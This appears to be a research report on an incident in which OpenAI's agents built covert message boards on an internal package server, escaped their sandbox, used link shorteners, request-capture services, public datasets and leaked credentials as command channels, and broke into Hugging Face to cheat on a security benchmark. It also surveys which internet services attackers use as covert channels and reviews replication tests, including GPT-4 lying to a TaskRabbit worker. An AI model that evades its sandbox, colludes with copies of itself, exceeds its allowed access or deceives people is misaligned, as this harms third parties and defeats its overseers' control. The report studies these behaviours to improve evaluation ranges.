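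The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of its data dates from 7 July or later. Training was outside its scope, so the account of the first board in May depends almost entirely on OpenAI. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says none of the redactions was important to its conclusions apart from those it points out. More may emerge, because in October 2026 OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for other unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026).

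### Unsolved tasks, long runs and training

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had solved all but 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one (0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700).

Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into with the specified flaw. That is higher than 22%, possibly because a model can sometimes capture the flag by another route.

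Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Some had far larger reasoning allowances in these tests than OpenAI's products offer. Agents that run for longer may be more likely to join because they have more time to come across the board and are more likely to run out of legitimate ideas. Difficult tasks also tend to take longer, so these figures can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time.

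Training probably contributed too. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning of models in training and found rare cases of agents communicating through improvised channels when the official collaboration tool was off. Typically, one agent left a note as a memory aid or to test a system, and another found it and inferred that other agents were present. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

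The research model had also trained while the first board existed. Erasing the board in July deleted the messages but left the model unchanged, which may help explain why its copies had a new board within days.

### What Artifactory supplied

Artifactory met all five requirements for a command channel.

| Requirement | What Artifactory supplied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shared writable state | A server that many containers could both read and write to | Agents left notes in files from May and in folder names from 8 July |
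| A common location | One of the few services within reach, with a listing of what others had fetched | 53 agents were posting within three hours |
| Recognition | Visible traces of other agents, and very little ordinary use | Agents quickly identified the messages as coming from other agents |
| Persistence | Files and folders that remained after a container stopped | Agents that arrived after 13 July found the board and copied its signing method |
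| Capacity | Short entries, but in very large numbers | Agents sent about 5,200 files in pieces |

In the read-write model, W and R were both 1 for every container that could use the board. F was also 1 for the agents that found the board, because they had few places to search and could find one another through Artifactory's listing.

It was easy to recognize that a message came from an agent, because agents had produced nearly everything else in that section of the server. The main board shared the section with about 18.8 million other entries, and on a first inspection METR judged that fewer than 5% of them came from ordinary package use. Most of the rest came from agents trying to cheat on their tasks. It was harder to tell which agent had written a message, and the signatures addressed that problem.

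### What an inventory would have to record

A tester wouldn't learn from the entry "package mirror" that agents could upload files, that many shared one login, or that any agent could read the names of folders others had created. WebCache is a similar case, since agents used it in May to read pages and also to post material to an outside site.

Testing file uploads would have exposed the first board but not necessarily its successor. METR found agents leaving messages in several other parts of Artifactory, including the descriptive fields attached to stored items. Some agents requested web pages with invented names, and the server stored those names where other agents could see them. These requests looked like reads but also wrote data. Lampson's example of a program that signals with read-only access works on the same principle.

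A tester should try every action an agent can take on each service, including requests that fail, and check from a second container whether anything has changed. The tester should repeat this check after every repair. Agents were using OpenAI's rebuilt server for messages two days after it came online on 6 July.

### What the incident can't show

The incident was an accident, so nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks with a server that refused all writing. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much further the agents got because of the board. The incident also doesn't show how often models without the same training would build a board.

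The later experiments in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) fill part of the gap by recreating the beginning of the incident offline, with agents that can't finish their task. One line of configuration listing a shared message board was enough for the agents to start coordinating there, although nobody had assigned them the board. This makes it more plausible that stuck agents will ask for help on whatever channel they can see. But the configuration line gave these agents the board's location, which OpenAI's agents had to find for themselves.

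*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* studies agents that share only a scratch store, a place for temporary files. Nobody tells them that the store is shared or that other agents exist. The paper reports that agents can coordinate through such a store without being prompted to, and it examines whether their joint success depends on the store. Its agents' tasks depend on one another, so they have an obvious reason to use each other's results. OpenAI's agents had independent tasks, apart from some duplicates, but many helped each other anyway.

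## What those agents used after reaching the internet

OpenAI's rebuilt package server kept the agents off the internet for about two days. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, one of them got through it to the public bug-tracking page of an open-source project. Over the next five days, agents used many public services, most of them built for software developers, and broke into Hugging Face. They had guessed that it might host ExploitGym's data or solutions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test.

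Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the attack, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and a companion replay that counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. An action is a logged step, such as running a command, so the total doesn't measure how much the agents communicated. About 44% of the actions took place on 11 July, the day agents first ran code on Hugging Face's machines.

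### Link shorteners and screenshot services

At first the agents could apparently load pages from much of the web but not submit forms or send data (R = 1 and W = 0 in the read-write model). This comes from Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a September 2026 investigation based on material the agents had left in public.

The agents used link shorteners to write data to public servers. A shortener has to store whatever each short link points to, so creating a link also stores data. Agents made almost a million links at one shortener, each holding a fragment of a program and the location of the next fragment. The investigators reassembled more than 80,000 programs and other payloads from these links, or roughly a dozen links per payload if they recovered most of what was there. Hugging Face told the investigators that it knew about the use of shorteners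 but not about this list of links, and that the payloads duplicated ones it already had.

Agents used a website screenshot service as a relay to sites they couldn't contact directly. The service opened pages in its own browser and returned a picture. OpenAI describes one case in which an agent retrieved data from Hugging Face this way and read the answer from the image.

A tester who listed web access as read-only would have made the same mistake here as with the package mirror.

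### A sandbox run by a customer of Modal

A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put an application online that ran code for CyberGym, another security benchmark. The application didn't require a login. Early on 9 July, an agent posted instructions on the internal message board for breaking into it, and by that evening two agents had full interactive control of the customer's container. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

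The sandbox gave the agents a computer outside OpenAI's network with its own internet connection. They ran programs and queried other services from it, and passed traffic through it. On 12 July they used it to download a 731 MB private file from Hugging Face, and later that day they connected it to Hugging Face's internal network. METR found that agents built and maintained shared tools that let an agent go online through this sandbox without repeating the break-in.

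OpenAI doesn't report how many agents used the sandbox, and its account differs from Hugging Face's on when they started. OpenAI says code first ran there at 08:30 on 9 July. Hugging Face's timeline has commands running on the outside sandbox from 04:01, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. OpenAI and Hugging Face may have counted different events as the start.

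### Request-capture services, paste sites and tunnels

A request-capture service gives its user a temporary web address and records everything sent to it. Developers use it to test webhooks, the automatic messages that one web service sends to another. The agents used it as a mailbox. According to noze, it was their main command channel, and they used more than a hundred addresses, each only once.

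Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) cites the timeline as showing that agents first sent data to such a service at 14:11 on 9 July and had a command channel at 15:36. They didn't run code on Hugging Face's machines until two days later, so the channel presumably began as a link to the outside sandbox.

The agents stored programs on paste sites, which keep a piece of text at a public link, and on file-drop sites, for a controlled machine to fetch. They also used these sites to return results. To relay traffic, they used short-lived tunnels, which are temporary connections to a machine that is otherwise hard to reach. The agents could not leave messages in the tunnels. Neither OpenAI nor noze gives a count for paste sites or tunnels.

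The agents used one message format across several of these services, so they could send the same message through a request-capture address or a dataset. Removing one service from a range might therefore do little to stop agents like these if another service can carry the same message.

The agents also never set up their own server. A range's lack of cloud hosts and domain registrars may therefore matter less than it seems if agents can use other people's machines and ordinary public websites instead.

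### Public datasets as dead drops

Hugging Face users publish datasets as repositories of files, and anyone can download the public ones. On 11 July an agent used one of these datasets to send commands to machines it had taken over inside Hugging Face. A program on each machine checked the dataset every few seconds for new commands and uploaded the results to it, so the agents and the machines never had to connect directly. OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 of these machines in all.

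Information also passed between agents through the dataset. That evening, an agent in a separate run read four result files from it without contacting the machines that produced them.

HiddenLayer (2026), a security company, identified two public repositories that the agents used as dead drops. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, which carries the company's report, gives a total of 544 objects, of which HiddenLayer retrieved 510. The objects included the agents' tools, command output and stolen files. The agents uploaded them over 8 hours and 36 minutes on 11 and 12 July, or about one a minute. Only part of their activity in those hours went through the two repositories, so the agents probably used datasets much more than these figures show.

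Datasets could also hold larger files than the internal board could easily handle. One agent uploaded a 16 MB archive in five parts, while agents using the board had to split files into far smaller pieces.

But strangers could read the repositories too. HiddenLayer's software copied the files without logging in. The files included working credentials for several services, which anyone else who found the repositories could have taken.

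Hugging Face also hosts small web applications, called Spaces, and noze lists an open Space among the agents' relays. In May, agents on an unrelated OpenAI workload had built their own relay of this kind and sent a Google search through it. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the May activity to the attack that Hugging Face disclosed in July.

### A storage account at another company

Another storage site was a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls only Organization 1. From 9 to 13 July, agents used this account to store credentials, responses from other services, and programs for later stages of the attack. OpenAI does not say how many files they stored. It found no effect on the company's data or systems beyond the use of the account.

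The account also gave agents a way back into OpenAI's network, because Artifactory, an internal server, could fetch software from it. An agent could upload a file to the account from outside and have Artifactory bring it in. On 13 July, agents used this route as part of an attack that gave them administrator rights on Artifactory. A test range with only the public storage or only the internal server would have missed this connection.

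### Credentials that other people had exposed

Paste sites and request-capture services often accept data from anyone, but publishing a dataset on Hugging Face requires an account. On 10 July, agents tried to create accounts there. According to METR, OpenAI has not observed any successful attempt.

The agents instead used credentials that were already public. That morning, one of them found 14 Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. A token is a string of characters that lets a program act as a particular user. The agent checked that the accounts could write to the platform, then posted the tokens to the internal board. In the read-write model, that post could change W from 0 to 1 for every agent that read it.

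According to OpenAI's list of events, agents also found credentials for the account at Organization 1 in an archive of public pastes at 18:14 on 9 July, and made their first upload 45 minutes later. In May, agents had found six exposed tokens and used them to create a Hugging Face repository.

As agents moved through Hugging Face's systems, they also took credentials that had never been public and posted some of them on the board. One GPT-5.6 agent used one of these posted credentials to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

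Testers would not see this route in a range without leaked credentials or unsecured third-party applications. If the range had a realistic file host with a working sign-up page, the tester would see agents fail to open accounts and might conclude that they couldn't publish anything there. Planting credentials would fix that, but the designer would then decide how many there are and how hard they are to find, so the result would show that agents can use leaked credentials but be much weaker evidence of how often they'd come across them on the internet.

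### Where the agents met

Agents kept using the internal board even with all these services available. METR estimates that by the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. They posted stolen credentials and working methods on the board, and new arrivals could read about the attack before using any public service.

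The agents used public services mostly to store files and send commands. One likely reason is that they already had a meeting place, which newcomers could find from inside their containers. To move the discussion to a public site, they would have had to get each newcomer onto the internet and then tell it where to look.

OpenAI's agents have nevertheless communicated in public on another occasion. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes agents posting 18,000 messages on a German wiki over six weeks, under 3,700 names. The agents, some of which may have used several names, shared test answers and ways around their sandbox's restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers later found more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had posted messages to one another. A public website can therefore serve the same purpose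 as the board, at least for agents that can post to it.

### The internal server and the internet compared

The table sets what Artifactory gave the agents on its own beside what they gained from public services.

| Function | Internal server | Public services |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Yes: most of the discussion, before and during the attack | Some results and tools left in public datasets |
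| A meeting place | Yes: agents found it from inside their containers | Little needed here; a public wiki in a separate episode |
| Storage that outlasts a run | Yes, but in small pieces | Datasets, paste sites, a link shortener and the account at Organization 1 |
| Relay to other websites | Yes, once agents had exploited its flaws | Screenshot service, tunnels, a Space and the Modal customer's sandbox |
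| Write access to other platforms | No, but agents shared credentials through it | Exposed credentials for Hugging Face and Organization 1 |
| Computing power outside OpenAI | No | The Modal customer's sandbox and Hugging Face's machines |
| Control of machines outside OpenAI | No | Request-capture services and public datasets |

A range with one shared, writable server could therefore reproduce much of how the agents organised themselves. To reproduce the last two rows, it would also need machines outside the agents' own network and a service that could be reached from inside and outside that network.

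The comparison can't show that internet access alone caused these differences, because the agents' goals also changed. On 8 July most were looking for help with their own tasks or for ways to fool the scorer. By 11 July hundreds were attacking a company, and they had no use for a channel to Hugging Face's machines until they controlled some. Their access to the internal server also grew, reaching administrator rights on 13 July.

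The number of agents also changed. OpenAI launched more on 10 and 11 July, and many runs stopped at about the same time, around the start of 12 July. METR doesn't know why they stopped. Heavy use of a service on 11 July may partly reflect how many agents were running that day.

Readers also can't use the published counts to rank the services by importance, because a link, an uploaded object and a message on the board are different units, and storing one program could take a dozen links. The counts also depend on who had records and what those records covered. HiddenLayer saw two repositories for part of a day, while Swarm traces uses links collected from one shortener over the whole attack.

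Nobody knows whether agents that lost the board but stayed online would have rebuilt it on a public site. The German wiki case makes that plausible, but the agents there had different tasks and may have had different access.

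## Which internet services ranges leave out

Ranges leave out more public services than the ones OpenAI's agents used in July. Human attackers already run command channels through other missing services, such as cloud storage, chat platforms and social networks, so leaving these out limits what a range can show about agents.

### What an outside service adds

A server inside a range serves only the machines in that range, but two copies of an agent in different companies or countries can open the same public website, even if they share no internal network.

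Many public services also put millions of users under one domain, the name in a web address. A company that wants to block one stranger's files on a cloud drive may have to block the whole service, which its own staff need. *Plug. Play. Persist. Inside a Ready-to-Go Havoc C2 Infrastructure* (2025), a study of an attacker's server in Microsoft's cloud, similarly notes that many organisations can't block a large provider's network addresses without cutting off legitimate services. In the *Web Service* entry of ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' methods, the US research organisation MITRE adds that machines on a network may already have been contacting the site long before an intrusion. On a range, a defender can usually block a server without disrupting anyone's work, because no staff depend on it.

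Most websites encrypt their connections, so the owner of a network can normally see which domain a machine contacts, when, and roughly how much data it sends, but not the message itself. Some companies decrypt their staff's traffic to inspect it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes that small and medium-sized firms often lack such inspection and seldom restrict which outside sites their machines can contact. For its risk model, it puts an intruder's chance of setting up a working command channel at such a firm at 90%, with a range of 80% to 100%, based on judgement rather than measurement.

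Encryption protects the connection only as far as the service. The service's operator can read whatever the agents haven't encrypted separately.

An outside service also keeps working when a copy of an agent is shut down. Suppose ten copies communicate only through a server on a machine that one of them controls. If a defender shuts that machine down, the other nine can no longer communicate with each other. They still could if they had used an outside file host. Human attackers have the same reason to use legitimate services. Recorded Future (2023), a security company, describes this as a way to counter the seizure of attackers' own servers.

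But the copies then depend on the host, which can delete the account and disconnect all of them at once. They would keep their 72 pairs only if they had a second service they could all find and use.

### Public cloud, domains and content delivery

Cloud companies rent out computers and storage over the internet. Rented storage gives agents shared writable state that persists, with far more capacity than a message board made of folder names. On a rented computer, an agent can also run its own programs, including a server. The copies still need another way to learn where to meet, because at first only the copy that rented the computer or storage knows its address.

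The owner of a domain name can point it at a new machine after losing the old one, so copies that know the name can find the channel again. A range can run its own domain name system, but without a registrar, a company that sells domain names, agents can't obtain new names during the test.

A content delivery network keeps copies of websites on servers around the world and passes visitors' requests to the site's own machine when necessary. Someone watching the visitor's network sees a connection to the delivery company. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) lists hosting behind these networks as one practice that makes malicious servers harder to identify. A delivery network mainly helps with location and reach, while the shared state usually remains on the machine behind it.

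Cloud companies, domain registrars and delivery networks can see and block different things. A cloud company knows which account rented a machine, how it was paid for and how much traffic it sends, but doesn't normally read everything its customers store. A registrar sees little of the traffic but can suspend the domain name. A delivery network can often read the requests it forwards and can stop forwarding them. Acting in time may be difficult because attackers can set up and abandon cloud machines before investigators work out what they were for, according to *Plug. Play. Persist. Inside a Ready-to-Go Havoc C2 Infrastructure*.

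### Messaging services

Chat platforms come close to providing a complete channel. A group chat keeps messages in order, shows which account posted each one and alerts members to new ones. The alerts meet part of Kemmerer's fourth criterion by starting the exchange. Without them, agents have to keep checking for messages. Agents can also recognize each other more easily in a private group, because accounts join by invitation. The copies still have to find out about the group, and each may need an account.

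CyberScoop's *Hackers are increasingly hiding within services such as Slack and Trello* quotes researchers who found that hackers abuse Telegram far more often than any other messaging service, with Discord second. They explain that both are free, easy for programs to use, and so popular that organisations find them hard to block. Hackers linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service have also abused Slack, a workplace chat platform.

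Calendars can also carry messages, because an appointment has room for text and several people can open it. Recorded Future (2026) reports that attackers have used calendar services as covert command channels. A tester might list a calendar under office software and not think of it as a messaging service.

A chat company can generally see which accounts communicate and when, and it can close an account or a group. On some platforms it can also read the messages, but with end-to-end encryption only the participants can. On a range, the tester usually runs the chat server and can keep a full record.

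### Social media

Copies of an AI agent that have never exchanged an address could find a common location on a social network by searching for the same phrase or looking at the same well-known account. Private cloud storage doesn't help them do this. Recognizing each other is harder, because strangers can also use the phrase or reply to a message that wasn't meant for them.

Many posts are short, so they are better suited to brief instructions or directions to another site than to files. *Enhanced Web Application Security Through Proactive Dead Drop Resolver Remediation* (Fuller, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who posted the disguised address of a server on X. Infected machines read the post to learn where to connect. If the attacker lost the server, they could post the address of another one. Security researchers call this kind of post a dead drop resolver.

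Anyone can read a public post, and the platform can remove it. But a disguised address may look like meaningless text, and the platform has little reason to pick it out from millions of other odd posts. Other users may still report it.

### Code, file and dataset hosting

File and code hosts can store large files for years, and many let anyone download them without an account. Code hosts also keep earlier versions, so an agent can recover a file that another copy of the agent has overwritten. Replies can also take forms other than files, as in MITRE's example of a compromised machine that returns its results by proposing a change to a software project.

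AgentCyberRange's code-hosting server offers much of the same storage as a public host, but an agent would lose access to it if the fictional company under attack shut the agent out. Defenders at the target company can't delete files on a public host themselves and have to ask the host to remove them.

Public package registries also distribute code that other people's computers routinely download and run. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) describes malware that used stolen publishing credentials to add itself to more packages without an operator's help. Agents that have only a read-only mirror of a registry can't attempt this kind of spread, however capable they are. The report also cites the security firm Sonatype, which counted more than 464,000 malicious open-source packages in the second quarter of 2026, 96.6% of them on a single registry, npm. That count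 covers malicious packages of every kind, so it doesn't measure command channels.

Hosts can scan files unless the uploader has encrypted them. According to Netskope's *Threat Labs Report* (2025), GitHub and the main cloud storage companies try to remove malicious files quickly, so an attack's success usually depends on whether a file spreads faster than the host acts. Some storage has no single host that can be asked to remove files. Recorded Future reports that one group sent part of its stolen data to a blockchain, a record kept by many independent computers, where ordinary takedown requests have little effect.

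### AI model interfaces

An AI model interface lets a program send requests to a model on a developer's servers and receive answers. An interface that keeps nothing another program can fetch provides no shared writable state. Some interfaces store files or conversations under a customer's account, and a program with the account's key can read and write them.

Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes malware that used storage in an OpenAI account to communicate with an attacker. Microsoft's investigators found it in July 2025 while responding to an intrusion that had lasted several months. The malware collected commands from the account, ran them and left the results there. It never used a model, and it didn't need a flaw in the interface, which stored and returned data as OpenAI had designed it to.

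OpenAI disabled the key and the account that it believed the attacker had used. An AI company can always see which account makes each request and disable that account or its keys. It has more difficulty reading the messages if the sender encrypts them, as this attacker did. Microsoft said that OpenAI would retire the interface in August 2026, but another interface that stores customers' data could serve the same purpose.

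AgentCyberRange leaves this one connection open, and other ranges may have to do the same for their agents to run. A tester could search AgentCyberRange's record of its agent's requests for messages between copies of the agent. The tester would also have to check whether the agent's key gives access to any storage and whether several copies share the key.

### Platforms built for AI agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site where AI agents post and comment while people look on. It has one well-known address, and its posts remain available after the agent that wrote them has stopped. Agents whose owners have never met can therefore use it as a common location with shared, persistent writable state. An agent that asks a question there can also expect other agents to read it, whereas OpenAI's agents had no reason to expect this of the German wiki.

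Recognition is only partly solved, because a reader can assume that many posts come from agents, but not that they come from copies of the same agent or from agents with the same goal. People can also tell their agents what to write, so a post isn't proof that the agent chose to send it. Another reason Moltbook is weaker evidence of spontaneous coordination than the Artifactory board is that its purpose is to get agents talking. The site's operator can read the public posts, delete them and close accounts.

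Agents also download "skills", packages of instructions and programs that give them new abilities. Recorded Future cites reports of malicious skills disguised as useful automation for OpenClaw, the open-source agent that AISI tested. A skill carries information only from its publisher to the agents that install it, so one publisher and 50 agents that install its skill make 50 ordered pairs in the read-write model.

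### How often malware uses legitimate services

ATT&CK's entry on web services describes three ways attackers use them. An attacker may send instructions through a service without getting a reply there, exchange messages in both directions, or post only the address of another server. MITRE notes that a machine receiving one-way instructions may send its results back through a different website, so a tester who watches only one service could see only half of the exchange.

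Companies that track attacks describe attackers' use of trusted internet services as common but seldom give an overall rate. In announcing its 2026 threat report, Cloudflare described attackers hiding their command traffic in Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and Amazon's cloud storage. Recorded Future, reviewing the first half of 2026, found that attackers were using trusted platforms more, but gave no figure.

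The largest recent count covers only dead drop resolvers, which are pages on legitimate websites where malware looks up a server's address. Fuller and colleagues analysed 100,000 malware samples from 2012 to 2022 and found that 8,906, or 8.9%, used them. These samples used 273 dead drops on seven websites, or about 33 samples per dead drop. Pastebin, a text-sharing site, accounted for 68% of cases. The count leaves out malware that exchanges commands or data directly through a website, so the share that used legitimate services in any way was presumably higher.

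The study also found that website operators have trouble recognising dead drops even when they can read them, because attackers disguise the addresses in many ways. But the malware has to contain the method for reading its own dead drops, so the researchers extracted that method, searched for other messages with the same disguise, and found 72 more dead drops. They report that 94.4% of these have since come down, which would be 68 of the 72. Georgia Tech, where most of the team worked, adds that 64.1% of the servers behind dead drops were still active on the day of the study.

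Recorded Future's *Threat Actors Leverage Internet Services to Enhance Data Theft* (2023) found that 25% of more than 400 malware families abused legitimate services, and that 68.5% of those families used more than one. A family can have one sample or thousands, so the 25% can't be directly compared with the 8.9%.

*Hiding in Plain Sight*, also from 2023, by Yao, Fuller and colleagues, found 893 such samples among 10,000. This rate matches the earlier 8.9% only by coincidence, because a security company had picked out 7,000 of the samples as likely cases. The study's more useful finding is that an average of 253 days passed between an attacker putting content on a website and someone detecting the malware that used it. Agents in AgentCyberRange have two hours per attempt, which is far too short to show how long a channel on a public site would last.

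Some widely quoted figures don't measure how often internet services are used to leave messages for another party to collect. InfoTrust's *Key findings Netskope Cloud and Threat Report 2026* reports that 12% of organisations detect employees' exposure to malware from GitHub each month, but this concerns how malware arrives, not how it communicates afterwards. Umayya, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Ink of the Android Malware World*, found that the share of malicious Android apps with tools such as proxies and private networks rose from 0.30% in 2012 to 50% in 2025, but those tools relay connections rather than store messages. The 2025 figure is also based on only 2,454 malicious apps, compared with 386,492 for 2022.

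### What highly autonomous agents would need

In March 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, published a report on what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article by the same authors, defines them as systems that could carry out operations that now take tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars.

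The report estimates that an early system of such agents would need tens to hundreds of high-end AI chips to run, and a similar number of virtual machines for the copies. A leading openly available model takes up roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes, compared with a few megabytes or less for well-known malware, so moving a whole model into a victim's network would be slow and conspicuous. The report predicts that agents would more often place a small program there and keep the model elsewhere. The command channel between the two would then need a service that both could reach, and a closed range has no such service.

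The report also predicts that coordination will differ from that of ordinary malware, which mostly waits for commands. Each copy could make its own decisions, so the copies would have to share information, divide the work and resolve disagreements. They might do this through a central controller, several layers of controllers, or a "swarm" with no controller. In any of these arrangements, copies could accidentally interfere with one another's work. The report predicts that they will use many of the same channels as human attackers, including cloud services and other legitimate platforms.

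Most of this is a forecast. The report suggests that such systems could become feasible between 2028 and 2030 if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every seven to eight months, as it has in the past, and sooner if it doubles faster. The strongest observed case available to the report was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to automate 80% to 90% of an operation against about 30 targets, though people still directed it.

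Four months after the report came out, the Hugging Face incident provided direct evidence for part of the forecast. Hundreds of agents shared knowledge, divided up an attack and ran programs on outside machines without any person telling them to. But OpenAI was still running the models and could stop them, so the incident doesn't show that agents could obtain enough computing power to run themselves or keep going after their developer shut them down.

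### Whether one web server can stand in for all of them

A range designer might argue that all these services are essentially servers that pass data from one copy to another. The July incident partly supports this, since the agents held most of their discussion on one package server.

But a plain web server that accepts uploads reproduces some properties of these services much better than others.

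| Property | One writable web server in a range | What the public service adds |
|---|---|---|
| Shared writable state | Reproduced | Rules about who may write |
| Capacity | Reproduced, and adjustable | Limits that differ between services |
| Persistence | Reproduced until the tester resets the range | An outside operator who may delete the data |
| Common location | Easier than on the internet | Thousands of possible places to meet |
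| Recognition | Easier than on the internet | Messages from strangers |
| Encryption | Reproduced for the connection | A separate company that can read what the network's owner can't |
| Global reach | Not reproduced | Access from unrelated networks |
| Trusted shared domain | Not reproduced | Legitimate users who would suffer from a block |
| Survival when a copy is lost | Reproduced if no copy controls the server | Survival when the whole target network is lost |

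Leaving out internet services can make coordination between agents look easier or harder than it would be on the real internet. Agents with one server to try will find each other more easily than they would among thousands of websites, so the range may overstate their ability to meet. A defender who can block that server without inconveniencing anyone will look more effective than a real company's security team. These two errors may not cancel out, and a tester can't measure them from the range alone.

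A designer can fix some of this with little work. Placing the server outside the fictional company's network, but still inside the range, would let agents keep their messages after the company shut them out. Adding a second server and switching off the first partway through the test would show whether the agents can move to the second. With ten copies and one server, switching off the server reduces the number of connected pairs from 90 to 0. With two servers, the number could return to 90, but only if all the copies find the second one. The test would measure how many do.

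Adding more servers to a range still wouldn't show which kind of service agents would choose on the internet, and the designer can't be sure of having thought of every kind. Recorded Future describes thieves who kept malicious code in customer records at Stripe, a payment company, and sent stolen card details back through the same company. Few people would have listed a payment company as a place to store files. The shared domain is the hardest property to add, because blocking a server disrupts nothing unless somebody in the range needs it for ordinary work.

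## Account creation, identity checks and payment

An agent usually needs an account to store files on a cloud drive or join a group chat. The provider may ask for an email address, a solved puzzle, a phone code, a payment card or an identity document, and it can close the account afterwards. OpenAI's agents got around these checks on Hugging Face by using other people's exposed credentials.

Ranges rarely include account creation, identity checks or payment. In a range that imitates a company, the accounts belong to fictional staff, so an agent steals a login instead of signing up. Such a range can show what agents do with an account but not whether they could open one.

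### The barriers in order

An agent usually needs an email address to create an account, because the service sends a confirmation link to it. Email providers have their own sign-up checks, so an agent without an address may have to pass two sets of checks. A tester who gives each agent a mailbox removes the email provider's checks from the test.

The service may then present a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for CAPTCHAs, reports that tests of web agents often filter out pages that have one or treat the puzzle as an incidental obstacle.

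Most online platforms text a code to the user's phone, as *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) notes. A test range can imitate this by showing the agent a code, but this only tests whether the agent can type the code into the right box, not whether it could get a phone number that a real platform would accept.

A payment card lets the service charge the customer and ties the account to someone a bank has already checked. Cloud hosts and domain registrars have more reason to ask for a card than social networks, which are mostly free. Banks and payment companies go further with "know your customer" (KYC) checks, asking for an identity document and often a selfie to compare it with.

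Once the account is open, a rate limit may cap how many messages or requests it can send in a given time. Many services also limit the number of accounts from one network address, and may suspend an account that looks automated or breaks their rules. A range can enforce rate limits with a few lines of code, but suspension needs a person or program to decide which behaviour looks suspicious.

Few services use all these checks, and some, including many paste sites, use none. A range that put every check in front of every service would therefore make some services harder to access than they are on the real internet.

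### Tests from 2023 and 2024

The best-known attempt by an AI model to get past a sign-up check dates from early 2023, when ARC Evals (now METR) was testing OpenAI's GPT-4. The model needed an account with a company that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee, but opening the account required solving a CAPTCHA. It hired a person through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to open the account.

ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much help the model had. The researchers gave it a TaskRabbit account, an email address, a phone number, a false name and a debit card with $250. A researcher operated the browser, following the model's commands. When another CAPTCHA appeared at login, the model planned to delegate it to another instance of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with a hint to go back to the worker. The worker then asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, and the model claimed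 to have a vision impairment. By the time it entered the last answer, the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the test.

ARC Evals had supplied the email address, phone number and card in advance, and the model never logged in to the account it had paid for. The episode is weak evidence that the model could open accounts, though it is good evidence that it would deceive a stranger.

The organisation's next study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), gave agents no such hints. It set them 12 tasks on real services, overseen by people who stepped in only when a model refused a task, not when it got stuck. Most tasks still came with account credentials, because agents often failed to create accounts themselves. One browsing session ended at a CAPTCHA.

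Some designers left the barriers out on purpose. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a personal sketch by an ARC Evals researcher, proposes a task in which the agent opens accounts with an email provider and with Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The task skips any bot detection, which it is not meant to test. The sketch aims for tasks that do not exaggerate how hard replication is. An agent that fails without the barriers would almost certainly fail with them, but the tester learns much less about the real service if the agent succeeds.

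Google DeepMind's 2024 tests of "self-proliferation" also combined real services with human help. An open-source version, Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, contains ten of the tasks, including setting up an email account, installing a model and creating a Bitcoin wallet. The agent has unrestricted web access. For the model installation, the tester supplies working cloud machines and a Hugging Face token, so the agent doesn't need its own account with the cloud provider or Hugging Face. By default, a person approves every step, partly to stop the agent from sending spam or deleting files.

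The tasks can also run as separate milestones, which show where an agent gets stuck. DeepMind measured in bits how much help an expert would have to give. For example, an expert who chooses one of eight equally likely next steps for the agent supplies three bits. With this method, a tester could report how much of a sign-up the agent did itself, not only that it had help.

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, found that agents were not close to succeeding on most tasks of this kind. *Gemma 2* (2024) reported that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 completed more milestones than Gemini 1.0 Ultra but failed even the easiest full task, the Bitcoin wallet.

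### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, is the most detailed of these tests on accounts and payment. It divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining money or computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running. It splits these into 20 task families. The institute's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

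The announcement describes five of the families.

| Task family | Ability | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Signup | Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account, with simulated email and text-message checks |
| Pass KYC Check | Obtaining resources | Produce a selfie and a matching false identity card that satisfy a simple checking system |
| Weight Exfiltration | Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures |
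| Recursive Replication | Installing copies | Set up a working copy on another machine that can then do the same |
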